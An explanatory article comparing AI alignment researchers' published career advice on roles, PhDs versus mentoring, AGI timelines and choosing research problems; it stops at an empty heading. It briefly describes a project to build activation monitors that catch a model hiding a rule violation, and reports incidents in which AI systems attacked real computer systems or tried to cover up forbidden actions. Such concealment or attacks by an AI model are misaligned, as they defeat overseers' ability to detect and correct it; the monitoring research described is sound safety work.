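# Career advice that AI alignment researchers have published for people entering AI safety

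## The guides, their authors and the jobs they describe

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. Alignment researchers, who work on the technical side of AI safety, try to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. Governance work deals with the rules, institutions and company practices that determine how people build and use AI. Since about 2021, several working researchers have published career guides for people who want to join the field.

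Alignment researchers wrote these guides partly because newcomers kept asking them for advice. Richard Ngo opens *AGI safety career advice* (2023) by explaining that people often come to him with career questions and that the guide summarizes his usual answers. He describes a young, small field in which many jobs are not advertised and have no settled route in. A friend of his has had four jobs at four leading alignment organizations, and none of those jobs existed until she suggested that the organization hire someone with her skills. People already working in such a field hold most of the knowledge about what the work is. The *Careers* page of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, lists posts by at least eight of them, including Andy Jones's appeal for engineers, Adam Gleave's case for doing a PhD and Neel Nanda's *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability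 Researcher*.

### Three authors and a fourth guide

The oldest of the three best-known guides is Rohin Shah's *FAQ*, which he dated January 4, 2021. Shah had recently finished a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley. His next job was research scientist on the technical AGI safety team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, according to *Rohin Shah*, a profile on the site of his old research center, CHAI. By December 4, 2025, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he was the company's head of AGI safety and alignment. He is probably still there, because the DeepMind Institute, the company's outlet for essays on AGI, has since listed one he wrote with Anca Dragan. The FAQ is for people who want to do technical research aimed directly at solving the alignment problem. It expressly excludes governance, field building (recruiting and training people for the field) and other supporting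 work.

Ngo's guide is broader. The AXRP podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (March 2022) introduced him as an OpenAI researcher on governance and forecasting who had earlier been a research engineer at DeepMind. He was still at OpenAI when he published his guide in May 2023. He has since resigned, and MATS's *Richard Ngo* page lists him as an independent researcher who studies how groups of AI agents combine into larger ones. (MATS is a mentoring program in which newcomers do several months of AI safety research under an experienced researcher.) Ngo starts with general advice, then covers alignment research and governance separately, beginning each part with recommendations mainly for students and people early in their careers. He then goes into detail that would also help someone further along, including his opinions of particular research directions and a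 list of about two dozen governance topics that he thinks lack an expert. He has little advice about government jobs, as he acknowledges.

Nanda's guide, which he rewrote in September 2025, covers one technical field, mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) when it produces an output. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page describes him as a senior research scientist who leads Google DeepMind's team in this field and has mentored about 50 people through the program. An October 2026 news report, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), still places him at DeepMind. He writes for people who know basic Python and some machine learning, and he takes them from their first coding exercises to job applications. He also uses the guide to invite readers to apply to work under him, and he discloses this interest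 and his bias toward his own field.

Nanda, Ngo and Shah have all worked at DeepMind, and all three helped with a fourth guide, Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Nanda helped Rogers-Smith to start it, Ngo commented on a draft, and Shah commented and supplied a good deal of the text. Their own three guides are therefore not independent opinions, and some of their agreement comes from colleagues who had already read and discussed each other's advice.

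Rogers-Smith wrote for people who knew the arguments for working on alignment but had not yet begun. He warned them early in the guide that alignment research may not be their best option, because great work in governance, security or grant-making probably does more good than mediocre technical work. He also expected some readers to think the guide harmful on balance, for instance because it might push people toward or away from a PhD. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reissued the guide with minor updates by Adam Jones. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours credits Rogers-Smith in its review of the field, *AI safety technical research*, and names Shah as one of the reviewers.

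### Shah's six roles

Rogers-Smith's guide is also the fullest public restatement of how Shah divides up the work. He introduces his list of roles as "almost all copied" from Shah's FAQ, but he made some changes, such as adding Anthropic in brackets to a remark about OpenAI's job titles and dating another remark to May 2022. The list therefore describes the field as it stood in 2021 and the first half of 2022.

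The advice distinguishes theoretical researchers, who work mainly by thinking and writing, from empirical researchers, who run experiments on existing AI systems. It also distinguishes research leads, who choose and direct projects, from research contributors, who carry them out. Shah adds professors and software engineers as separate roles.

| Role | What the person does | Skills the role needs |
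|---|---|---|
| Theoretical research lead | Proposes and leads projects that take a lot of thought and writing, and perhaps a little programming | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste; strong knowledge of alignment |
| Theoretical research contributor | Helps to carry out such projects; a rare job, which in May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of at only one organization, the Alignment Research Center | No general list; Rogers-Smith refers readers to the center's hiring post |
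| Empirical research lead | Proposes and leads projects that achieve or explain something new with current AI systems | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning; moderate programming and engineering |
| Empirical research contributor | Works in a team on projects that other people have proposed | Strong programming and, in most jobs, strong machine-learning engineering; moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment |
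| Professor | Leads a research agenda, mentors graduate students through it and teaches | Strong research taste and knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication |
| Software engineer | Builds tools for working with very large models and reorganizes code so that experiments go faster | Strong software engineering, ideally already in hand |

"Research taste" is the field's term for the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Theoretical leads need the most of it because they have the weakest feedback loops, meaning they wait the longest to learn whether something they tried worked. A theorist can spend a year on a bad idea without getting a result that exposes the mistake, while an experimenter may find out within days. Some theoretical work is mathematical and ends in a theorem or a new formal framework. The rest is conceptual and closer to philosophy, with mathematics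 as one way to check whether anyone has solved the problem.

In the guide, Rogers-Smith quotes DeepMind's rough test for its research engineers as a bar for empirical contributors. The test was whether a candidate could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

The passage copied from Shah says that people should aim to be software engineers only if they already have the skills or can gain them quickly, or if they could become world-class at it and at nothing else on the list. Rogers-Smith's own advice is more encouraging, but it is addressed to people who are already strong engineers. He suggests that they consider applying at once, and quotes Anthropic's view that long experience of writing code is the hard part and that the company can teach the machine learning. The two positions are compatible, but read separately they would give quite different impressions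 of how much the field wanted engineers.

### Why Shah separates leads from contributors

Leads add value mainly by picking good projects and steering them, while contributors do so mainly by executing projects fast. The main reason the guide gives for separating the two roles is a difference in training. As far as Shah could tell, the people who ended up choosing and leading projects mostly had PhDs, even at organizations that did not ask for one. A newcomer can therefore use the categories to decide which preparation to consider, but they are a less reliable picture of how a team spends its week.

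Shah says nobody can fully separate the two activities, because leads still have to execute and contributors still have to decide what to try next. DeepMind called the two jobs research scientist and research engineer. People in either job could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and collaborators that it was worth doing, but the company expected scientists to lead.

To illustrate the division, suppose that a group sets out to build a monitor that detects when a model is hiding that it broke a rule, even though its written reasoning never mentions it. The monitor would inspect the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it works. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward immediate safety problems and wants monitors that inspect activations. People now catch much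 bad behavior by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

The lead first has to decide whether this is the right question and what would count as an answer. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues say that their own team looks for problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well and that suit its particular strengths, and that it measures progress by experiment. The lead might insist that the monitor catch cases that a second AI model misses when it reads the same transcripts, since otherwise nobody needs the monitor. Because no one knows for certain when an ordinary model is concealing something, the lead might also have the group train a test model to conceal one particular thing, so that they know the right answers in advance. Later, the lead decides whether the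 results justify another month of work.

The contributor runs the experiment by collecting transcripts with and without concealment, recording the activations for each, and fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of transcript. Suppose the probe scores 95 percent on new transcripts. A good contributor distrusts that score, because every transcript with concealment might also involve deleted files, and the probe might have learned to detect file deletion. The contributor builds a new test set in which honest transcripts also involve deleted files. If the score falls to 60 percent, the group knows that its first result was mostly an artifact.

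The software engineer may never look at the probe. The test model is too large for one graphics processor, so the engineer writes the system that spreads it over several and saves the activations without slowing everything down. The engineer also reorganizes the group's code so that repeating the experiment on a different layer of the network takes a few minutes instead of a day. Rogers-Smith points out that some of this work requires no knowledge of machine learning.

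The same example shows the overlap. The contributor's suspicion about deleted files took research taste, and it changed the project more than most of the lead's decisions did. The lead could not have judged the 95 percent figure without understanding how the contributor had put the data together. AI tools increase the overlap. By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers to make language models a core part of how they write research code, and a contributor who does so spends less of the day programming and more of it deciding what to run and whether to believe the results.

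### How laboratories have divided the work since

In 2022 Rogers-Smith already thought that the boundary between researcher and engineer was "dissolving" at Anthropic and OpenAI. He believed that both companies cared less about PhDs as a signal and that their research depended more on large-scale engineering than on finding new directions. He noted that such companies called everyone a "member of technical staff."

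Evidence about 2025 and 2026 is patchy and consists mostly of job titles and passing remarks. A June 2025 copy of Shah's forum profile still mentions separate research scientist and research engineer roles in safety and alignment, although he may have written that line earlier. DeepMind seems to apply the distinction less strictly than it did. According to Rogers-Smith, it required a PhD for the research scientist title in 2022, but Nanda is now a senior research scientist there without one. Wiblin writes in an article on Nanda's career that Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual contributor and took over the interpretability team when its lead stepped down.

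After leaving OpenAI, Ngo told the podcast Manifold that it would have been hard to create an unusual job for himself at DeepMind because of its attention to academic credentials when he worked there. He became an in-house futurist at OpenAI because, he says, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted one and messaged him on Facebook. He added that Elon Musk's company xAI goes furthest in the opposite direction from DeepMind. Musk does not believe in the term "researcher" and regards everyone as an engineer of some type, a view Ngo thought was a little misguided.

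Of the three main authors, only Shah has had the career you would expect from his list, from a PhD to a research scientist's job to running a team. Although this is a tiny sample of unusually successful people, their careers suggest treating the six roles as descriptions of skills that teams need, which one person may combine or move between. 80,000 Hours uses the roles in roughly this way. Its review keeps the terms "lead" and "contributor" but tells strong software engineers to apply directly for empirical contributor jobs, without treating engineering as a separate track.

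Some of the work has also changed since Shah wrote his list. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put significant effort into investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and into explaining the causes to the public. These projects start with an incident that has already happened, often outside the team, so the lead has much less freedom to choose the question.

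## How to learn research: short experiments or a PhD

People aiming for any of Shah's roles first have to learn how to do research, and the advice on where to learn it conflicts. Nanda wants newcomers to be running their own small experiments within about a month. Adam Gleave, an alignment researcher who has a PhD and enjoyed doing it, thinks people who hope to lead research should usually do one too. A PhD takes years, so the choice depends heavily on how long people expect research to need humans as well as AI systems.

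### Nanda's three stages

Nanda limits the first stage, learning the basics, to a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. In that time newcomers study linear algebra, write a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch, and learn a few standard techniques well enough to code them on a small model. He warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code, a mistake he often sees academics make. He wants people to use language models as tutors, but not to paste in their code while still learning to write it themselves.

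One exercise from that month is to make a "steering vector" for happiness. The learner has a large language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them all through GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model. For each prompt the learner records the activations halfway through the network, in the residual stream, which is the running set of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Nanda says to leave out the first token (word or word fragment) of each prompt because its activations are anomalous. The learner then averages the two groups and subtracts:

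*v* = average activations on happy prompts − average activations on sad prompts

Next, the learner gives GPT-2 some new prompts and adds *c* × *v* to the residual stream while it generates replies, where *c* sets how strongly *v* is applied. Another language model rates how happy the replies sound, and the ratings should go up. The effect varies a lot with *c*, so the learner has to try several values. The exercise might take an afternoon, and it includes collecting data, choosing a measure and deciding whether to believe the result. The learner could also add a random vector of the same length to check that the ratings don't rise with just any added vector.

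The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects that last one to five days each. A typical one repeats a published result on a newer model and then extends it a little. Nanda tells people not to look for the best project, since they won't find it, and to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. He also tells them to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong. In the third stage, the projects become sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, people start a new project by default and continue the old one only if it is going really well. Nanda expects beginners' ideas to be poor, and this rule keeps them from spending months on the first ambitious one. He also wants them to publish what they find, because good public work is their best credential.

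The stages are in this order because Nanda sorts research skills by how long feedback takes and tells newcomers to start with those with the quickest feedback.

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up on a direction; spotting a bad idea before spending a project on it |
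| Months | Coming up with good research ideas, the core of research taste |

When beginners need a skill that takes a long time to learn and they don't have it yet, Nanda suggests they "cheat," for instance by extending someone else's paper or taking an idea from a mentor. He advises them to ignore research taste at first.

*So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by a researcher outside interpretability who has a PhD in combinatorics and works at the small organization Timaeus, similarly argues that three to six months of pure "upskilling" is usually inefficient. People who start on an open problem find out what they need to learn and end up with a project to show employers.

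Nanda's schedule suits his own field best, because experiments there are cheap and quick. The schedule also gets people to independent research sooner than to a job. He says the curriculum is often enough for an academic lab, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering. He adds that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. In Wiblin's December 2025 interview, Shah likewise saw demand for software engineering rising relative to demand for machine-learning research.

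### Ngo puts the mentor first

Ngo agrees that newcomers should work with neural networks early. He says they can begin deep-learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics, and that people from physics and mathematics often waste time on theoretical foundations because they don't realize how shallow the field is. He thinks coding matters more. He advises junior researchers who want to do purely conceptual work to assume that it is useless until someone turns it into code or a theorem, and that they will have to do that themselves.

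But he advises people with little research experience to look, above all, for the best mentor they can find, in a professor's lab or an internship at an AI company. He thinks a shortage of mentors limits the growth of alignment research, and that most of the best mentors work on something else. He therefore considers a mentor from outside the field acceptable for a short stint. Because a PhD is long and he thinks AGI is close, he advises students to check before starting one that their supervisor would welcome alignment-relevant work.

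Nanda also calls finding a mentor a major priority, but he doesn't tell people to wait for one before they start. He suggests writing to a paper's first author, who has more time than the famous last author, and asking for a short conversation about a project that builds on the paper. People will have such a project from the first two stages.

### Gleave's argument for a PhD

Shah had already suggested that most research leads have PhDs because the degree teaches research skills that are hard to learn in other ways, according to Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Shah did not think a PhD was essential. In April 2022 he could name ten people without one who were working as research leads and seemed clearly worth funding, although he thought several of them might do much better work in five years if they got a PhD.

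Gleave argues this more fully in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, written with help from Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan. He reasons that AI safety badly needs people who can come up with new research agendas, judge them and teach others to do so. He also thinks this ability takes around five years to acquire and can't be taught directly, and that people get it by trying many ideas and learning which ones fail.

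The third premise is that students learn faster with a mentor than from experiments alone. Testing an idea by experiment can take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often tell within minutes that it leads nowhere. A student who brings an idea to a supervisor every week gets feedback on about fifty ideas a year instead of two. Gleave advises students to learn to predict this feedback and the reasoning behind it, and to do the same with as many good researchers as they can find. Eventually they will start to disagree with their supervisor for good reasons, and by then they are on their way to leading research.

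He then argues that a good PhD program provides these conditions and that the alternatives usually don't. The student gets a supervisor who benefits from the student's success, and three to five years of funding, which is enough time for at least two risky agendas. Independent researchers mostly work alone. Engineers at companies learn to execute faster than PhD students do, but they often carry out an agenda that someone above them has set. Safety nonprofits also tend to have fixed agendas, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well.

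Gleave recommends a PhD as the default only for people who want to become research leads, and says that it is not the best preparation for most jobs in AI safety. He thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. He concedes that PhDs do little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, and that many students have poor mental health.

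Readers criticized several of these steps. One argued that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing and sometimes reward fraud, so almost any other job would be better preparation unless the student has an honest and capable supervisor. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and told applicants to question a supervisor's current students before accepting an offer. But he thought that even an ordinary PhD trains people to compare a method against a baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often found these habits missing in AI safety work by people with neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

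Another reader said that almost everyone they knew who avoided PhDs did so for personal reasons, mainly fear of misery, and because of AI timelines. Gleave replied that much of the misery comes from trying to create something new with little feedback, which future research leads will face anywhere.

### The case against

While doing a PhD, Marius Hobbhahn found it much less useful than he had expected, and he usually advised people not to start one. He granted that PhD students come to understand one topic very deeply and get used to handling a problem alone, and that a PhD is nearly always necessary to become a professor. But he thought people could learn most of the same skills in an industry research job "with less suffering."

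In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, someone who started one and quit writes that they regularly thought of experiments but didn't run them because they lacked the computing hardware. This weakens Gleave's claim about academic freedom, at least for experiments on large models.

Nanda has no PhD and thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one, which he says biases him. His main objection is that a PhD takes four to six years, which a person could spend gaining direct experience at an industry lab. He accepts that a PhD offers unusual autonomy and is a good place to learn to set an agenda. He cares most about working with a better researcher, and he thinks the differences between supervisors are larger than the differences between universities and companies. He also thinks people who enroll should feel free to leave. He told Wiblin that "You should just view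 PhDs as an environment to learn and gain skills," and his guide suggests looking seriously at other options at least every six months.

### Does the degree build taste, or the mentor?

Gleave's third premise supports mentoring more directly than it supports PhDs, because his argument depends on frequent feedback from a good researcher. He puts the minimum for most people at an hour every other week. MATS participants typically meet their mentor every week for several months, so they meet this minimum without a five-year commitment, while some PhD students with famous supervisors probably don't meet it at all. A PhD student could still get far more feedback in total than a MATS participant.

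Hobbhahn was answering an online question from a graduate student who was only about 20 percent confident that a PhD in general improves taste, but about 70 percent confident if the supervisor had good taste and enough time. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the supervisor.

Shah's observation that leads tend to have PhDs doesn't settle whether a PhD is the better way to learn research. The pattern came partly from DeepMind requiring its research scientists to have one. Universities also select people who can already do research. Rogers-Smith estimated that applicants needed roughly one first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference for a decent chance at a top-20 machine-learning program. Many of the people admitted might have become leads without a PhD, and Gleave acknowledged that admissions could explain much of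 the success he had seen among students with imperfect supervisors.

Mentoring programs have the same problem. Wiblin reports that seven of the roughly 50 junior researchers Nanda has mentored now work at major AI companies. That figure may understate their success, since it leaves out anyone at a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. It also covers only one unusually prominent mentor, so it can't be taken as a placement rate for MATS. Nanda chooses participants partly by a small research project that newcomers often do over a weekend, so the people he admits have already shown some talent for the work. He says that participants who are new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months, but we don't know what they would have done without him.

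The graduate student proposed a fair test, which is to randomly assign people who are undecided about a PhD offer to accept or decline it. For a mentoring program, it would be easier and almost as informative to compare the careers of applicants who just got in with those of applicants who just missed. Without such a comparison, the main evidence for mentors is that Gleave, Ngo and Nanda all stress their importance despite disagreeing about much else. I would still give the case for mentors more weight than the case for a PhD.

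### Is there still time?

Rogers-Smith wrote in 2022 that a PhD looks like a poor choice if AGI is five years away, because students would probably graduate too late to do useful work, but that this is less of a problem if AGI is 15 years away. Gleave also conceded the point about five years, but thought ten would leave enough time. A reader pointed out that people who expect AGI *within* ten years must allow for it arriving next year. Another reader answered that research need not be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research, say, three times as good, doing it for half as long could still be worth it.

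A rough calculation can illustrate that reply. Suppose that a PhD takes five years, produces nothing useful during that time and triples the value of each later year. If *T* years remain before AGI, going straight to work yields *T* and the PhD yields 3 × (*T* − 5), so the PhD is better only if more than seven and a half years remain. If the student's research is half as useful as ordinary work, the threshold falls to six and a quarter years. If it is just as useful, the student loses nothing by doing the PhD, even if AGI arrives before graduation. The factor of three is only an illustration, but the result shows why Ngo insists on a supervisor who welcomes alignment research, and why another of Gleave's readers thought he had overstated the downside for students who work on safety throughout.

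Recent forecasts are much shorter than those thresholds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their update draws on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. A student who applies to PhD programs this winter would start in the fall of 2027 and finish between 2031 and 2033.

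These forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's central date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Before the November update, Kokotajlo expected the AI researcher sooner than the others did, but he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters published the November update in a hurry and say it may contain modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that there are many skeptics. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is still before students who start a PhD next year would graduate.

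A new PhD is therefore hard to justify in late 2026 as preparation for work that starts after graduation. It can still make sense for someone who would do useful safety research from the first year under a good supervisor and would leave if something better came up. Short timelines are also a problem for Nanda's route. Someone who starts now and then spends several months in a mentoring program will be a junior researcher in the second half of 2027, around when the forecasters think companies may stop needing junior researchers.

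### What is left for people to learn

AI has already caught up with experts in part of what the guides call research taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight open-ended problems from AI research. The problems are set in advance, and the model designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments so that programming skill doesn't affect the score. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

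The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. The efficiency estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight problems, but the model was more efficient even at the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress in final scores has been steadier, with a doubling time of nearly 15 months.

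The test did not include choosing the problem. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* similarly distinguishes deciding what to work on from deciding how to do it, and the evidence still suggests that people are better at the first. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tried, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and human researchers score an estimated 77 percent. *TASTE* has only 92 pairs, so chance could move the model's score by about ten points either way. Anthropic has also released a stronger model since.

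Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a model would lose points for having better ideas than theirs.

Nanda tells beginners to start with the skills that have fast feedback, but AI now has most of those skills. People seem to keep an edge in proposing and judging ideas, which he tells beginners to leave until later. Beginners still need some of the skills he puts first, since someone who has never debugged an experiment will struggle to notice when an AI agent's result is wrong. But they probably need less practice at them than he assumed in September 2025, and should probably start proposing and judging ideas sooner.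 With agents running the experiments, beginners can try many more ideas in a month, though they still need a good mentor or a long wait to find out whether an idea was worth trying.

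## How to choose a problem: your own judgement or an expert's

A beginner can take ideas for short projects from papers or a mentor, but anyone who stays in research eventually has to decide which problem is worth years of work. Some people trust an experienced researcher's answer. Others try to develop an "inside view", a model detailed enough that they can reason about the problem themselves instead of relying on experts' conclusions. Nanda wrote an essay on how to form inside views, in which he said people often wildly overrate them, and he and Shah then argued about this in public.

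### Nanda and Shah on inside views

Nanda granted that an inside view can be motivating and that good research is hard without one. But he thought many people, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, cared too much about having one. He argued that nobody can work everything out from first principles, and he knew people who did great safety work without an inside view. He had also found it stressful to form his own, and he guessed that perhaps 40 percent of people who try have similar trouble.

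Shah replied that Nanda had left out the main reason for researchers to form their own views, and he quoted Nanda's earlier writing as evidence. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they make them better if they understand why the work matters. Shah considered research mostly separate from the usual debate about whether people are more likely to be right if they think for themselves or trust the experts, because researchers have to go beyond what the experts already know.

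In an example Shah had already published, a newcomer called Bob asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what is most valuable to work on. She says it is probably the robustness of neural networks, meaning how reliably they behave on unusual or hostile inputs. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what might prevent it, and "robustness" is only the closest word for one part of that picture. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't mean and that does nothing for alignment.

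Suppose Bob thinks it over and decides that impact regularization is more valuable. (This means discouraging an AI from changing the world more than its task requires.) If Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on Alice, but what he actually has to do is choose a project. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness and a 50% chance on his own topic. Robustness is then the better choice only if

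0.01 × value of progress on robustness > 0.50 × value of progress on impact regularization

Progress on Alice's topic would have to be more than 50 times as valuable as progress on Bob's for Bob to choose it. Shah thinks that is unlikely, so Bob should work on his own topic.

Bob can believe Alice and still not follow her. To use invented numbers, if he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that progress on robustness is worth ten times as much as progress on impact regularization, and a 20 percent chance of the reverse, then progress on robustness is worth about three times as much on average. But Bob is 50 times less likely to make progress on robustness than on impact regularization, his own topic, so he can expect to do about 17 times as much good by working on his own topic.

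Shah said he should probably add another option to the example, in which Alice is available to mentor Bob and he carries out her research agenda. Shah thought this would probably do more good than either of Bob's other choices. He doesn't estimate Bob's chance of success with her help. If it rose from 1 to 10 percent, for example, her topic would have to be only a little more than five times as valuable as Bob's to be the better choice. At 25 percent it would have to be more than twice as valuable, and at 50 percent any advantage would be enough. The danger is therefore in taking a topic from an expert without the reasoning behind it, which a mentor can supply.

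Shah's figures may overestimate Bob's chance of success on his own idea. Ngo warns that most research fails, and Nanda says novices often become convinced of a direction well before they can recognize a bad one. If Bob had only a 5 percent chance on his own topic, the threshold would drop from 50 to 5 even without a mentor. Shah also assumes that topics rarely differ in value by a factor of 50. But Ngo describes research as very heavy-tailed, meaning a few projects and directions account for most of the success. If so, such large differences could be common.

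Nanda agreed that people who want to become research leads need an inside view, whether or not it makes them more accurate, and said he had understated this. He thought they could develop one on the job or during a PhD. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, and had often seen others push them to form inside views. This surprised Shah, who thought those people only needed to understand the arguments well enough to answer new questions sensibly. Shah accepted that a researcher could reasonably choose a field by trusting other people and then develop an inside view of that field alone.

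Shah and Nanda formed their own views in very different ways. Shah said he did it by "locking myself in my room for months and meditating on safety," along with a lot of reading and conversations with other graduate students. He thought doing safety research had contributed little. He agreed that people who work on one topic naturally form an inside view of it, but an overall view of the risk from AI seemed to him to come from thinking, because nobody can run experiments on AGI. Nanda finds long periods of solitary thought exhausting and learned more from working in the field and meeting people with different agendas. He concluded from Shah's account that his own advice might not suit everyone.

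Nanda's main exercise is to break a large claim, such as that working to reduce the risk from AGI is valuable, into smaller claims, then break those down in turn. Shah thought the size of the resulting tree of claims was a good measure of someone's inside view, because it shows how far they can go before they have to trust somebody else. He was less sure that beginners should build an inside view this way, because their first breakdown will probably be bad.

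### Ngo's ranking and the replies to it

In May 2023, Ngo gave newcomers much the same kind of answer as Alice gives Bob, but added reasons and reading lists. His *AGI safety career advice* names three directions he thought most promising and three he thought many newcomers overrated.

| Direction | What researchers try to do | Ngo's opinion in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Use powerful models to give better feedback to models in training | Promising, especially if companies adopt it widely |
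| Mechanistic interpretability | Understand how networks work internally | Promising, and much easier to do outside AI companies than scalable oversight |
| Alignment theory | Find formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI | Promising because even partial success could matter a lot, though he was not optimistic about any particular approach |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Have an AI work out what a person wants while it is uncertain about the person's goals | Overrated |
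| Natural abstractions | Find concepts that people and AI systems would both arrive at | Overrated |
| Myopic agents | Rely on AI systems that look no further than the next step, for instance by only predicting the next word | Overrated |

He also saw value in evaluations of how dangerous models are, in searches for inputs that make a misaligned model misbehave, and in threat modeling, the study of how AGI could lead to catastrophe. Threat modeling was the main exception to his warning that junior researchers' conceptual work is useless until it yields code or a proof, though he found most of it too vague to help. He told readers to look hard for the basic reason a research direction should succeed, because mathematics or a complicated algorithm can hide the lack of one.

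Within scalable oversight, Ngo most often recommended debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. One reader objected that debate helps only if the systems are trying to win, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. The reader advised newcomers to study debate just long enough to learn which assumptions it needs, and then to work on those. A defender of debate answered that researchers only have to align an AGI that can then align its successor. The critic replied that they still had no idea when that approach would fail.

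Natural abstractions is the research program of John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Chan, Lang and Jenner explain the idea in *Natural Abstractions*, one of the two critiques that Ngo cited. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair. Most minds have to predict similar things, so they may end up with similar concepts. If AI systems share our concepts, a theory of those concepts might help people find them inside a neural network.

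Ngo originally wrote that he had seen compelling critiques of the core intuitions behind the work he advised against. A reader pointed out that both critiques of natural abstractions supported its core idea and found the weaknesses elsewhere. Chan, Lang and Jenner called it an important direction for alignment. The other critic had independently formed the same hope for it, but complained that one of Wentworth's main theorems holds only for infinitely many variables and so implies nothing about real objects, such as windows. The reader concluded that natural abstractions might be a better-than-average choice for a newcomer. Ngo agreed to edit the passage and now writes only that many newcomers overrate the work.

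That newcomer would have joined a very small group. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the subject, and it lists work as recent as 2025. Evaluations, which Ngo considered less central, have become much more prominent. ARC Evals, the group he pointed readers to, is now METR, the evaluator whose estimate was used in the November forecasts.

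### How quickly expert opinion changed

Interpretability has changed the most for newcomers. Ngo recommended several strands of it, including superposition, in which a network stores several concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Many researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate a model's activations into individual concepts, with only a few active at a time. By September 2025, Nanda was calling incremental work on them a fad, by which he meant papers that slightly improved the design or just tried it on another task, including some he had worked on. He thought such papers had made sense while sparse autoencoders looked as if they might transform the field. He still recommends sparse autoencoders as a tool, particularly for exploring strange behavior when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

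Nanda had also given up on complete reverse engineering, or translating a whole network into something a person can understand. The goal used to excite him very much, but he now thought it "basically doomed." In his view, models contain some high-level structure that people can understand, plus a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. He thought this tail ruled out guarantees about what a model will do, but that researchers could often ignore it when building something useful, such as a way to detect lying. He had become more optimistic that interpretability would help with safety.

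People who chose their topic in 2023 because Ngo or Nanda recommended it may have had trouble noticing when the reasons no longer applied. Nanda says he often sees newcomers working on topics the field has moved on from, because they are still catching up on the literature and don't realize that opinion has changed. This is another reason to develop an inside view, even if the expert was right at the time. Nanda presents his own list as nudges, and he tells readers who believe in something he criticizes to try it, since he may be wrong.

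### The case for harder, less defined problems

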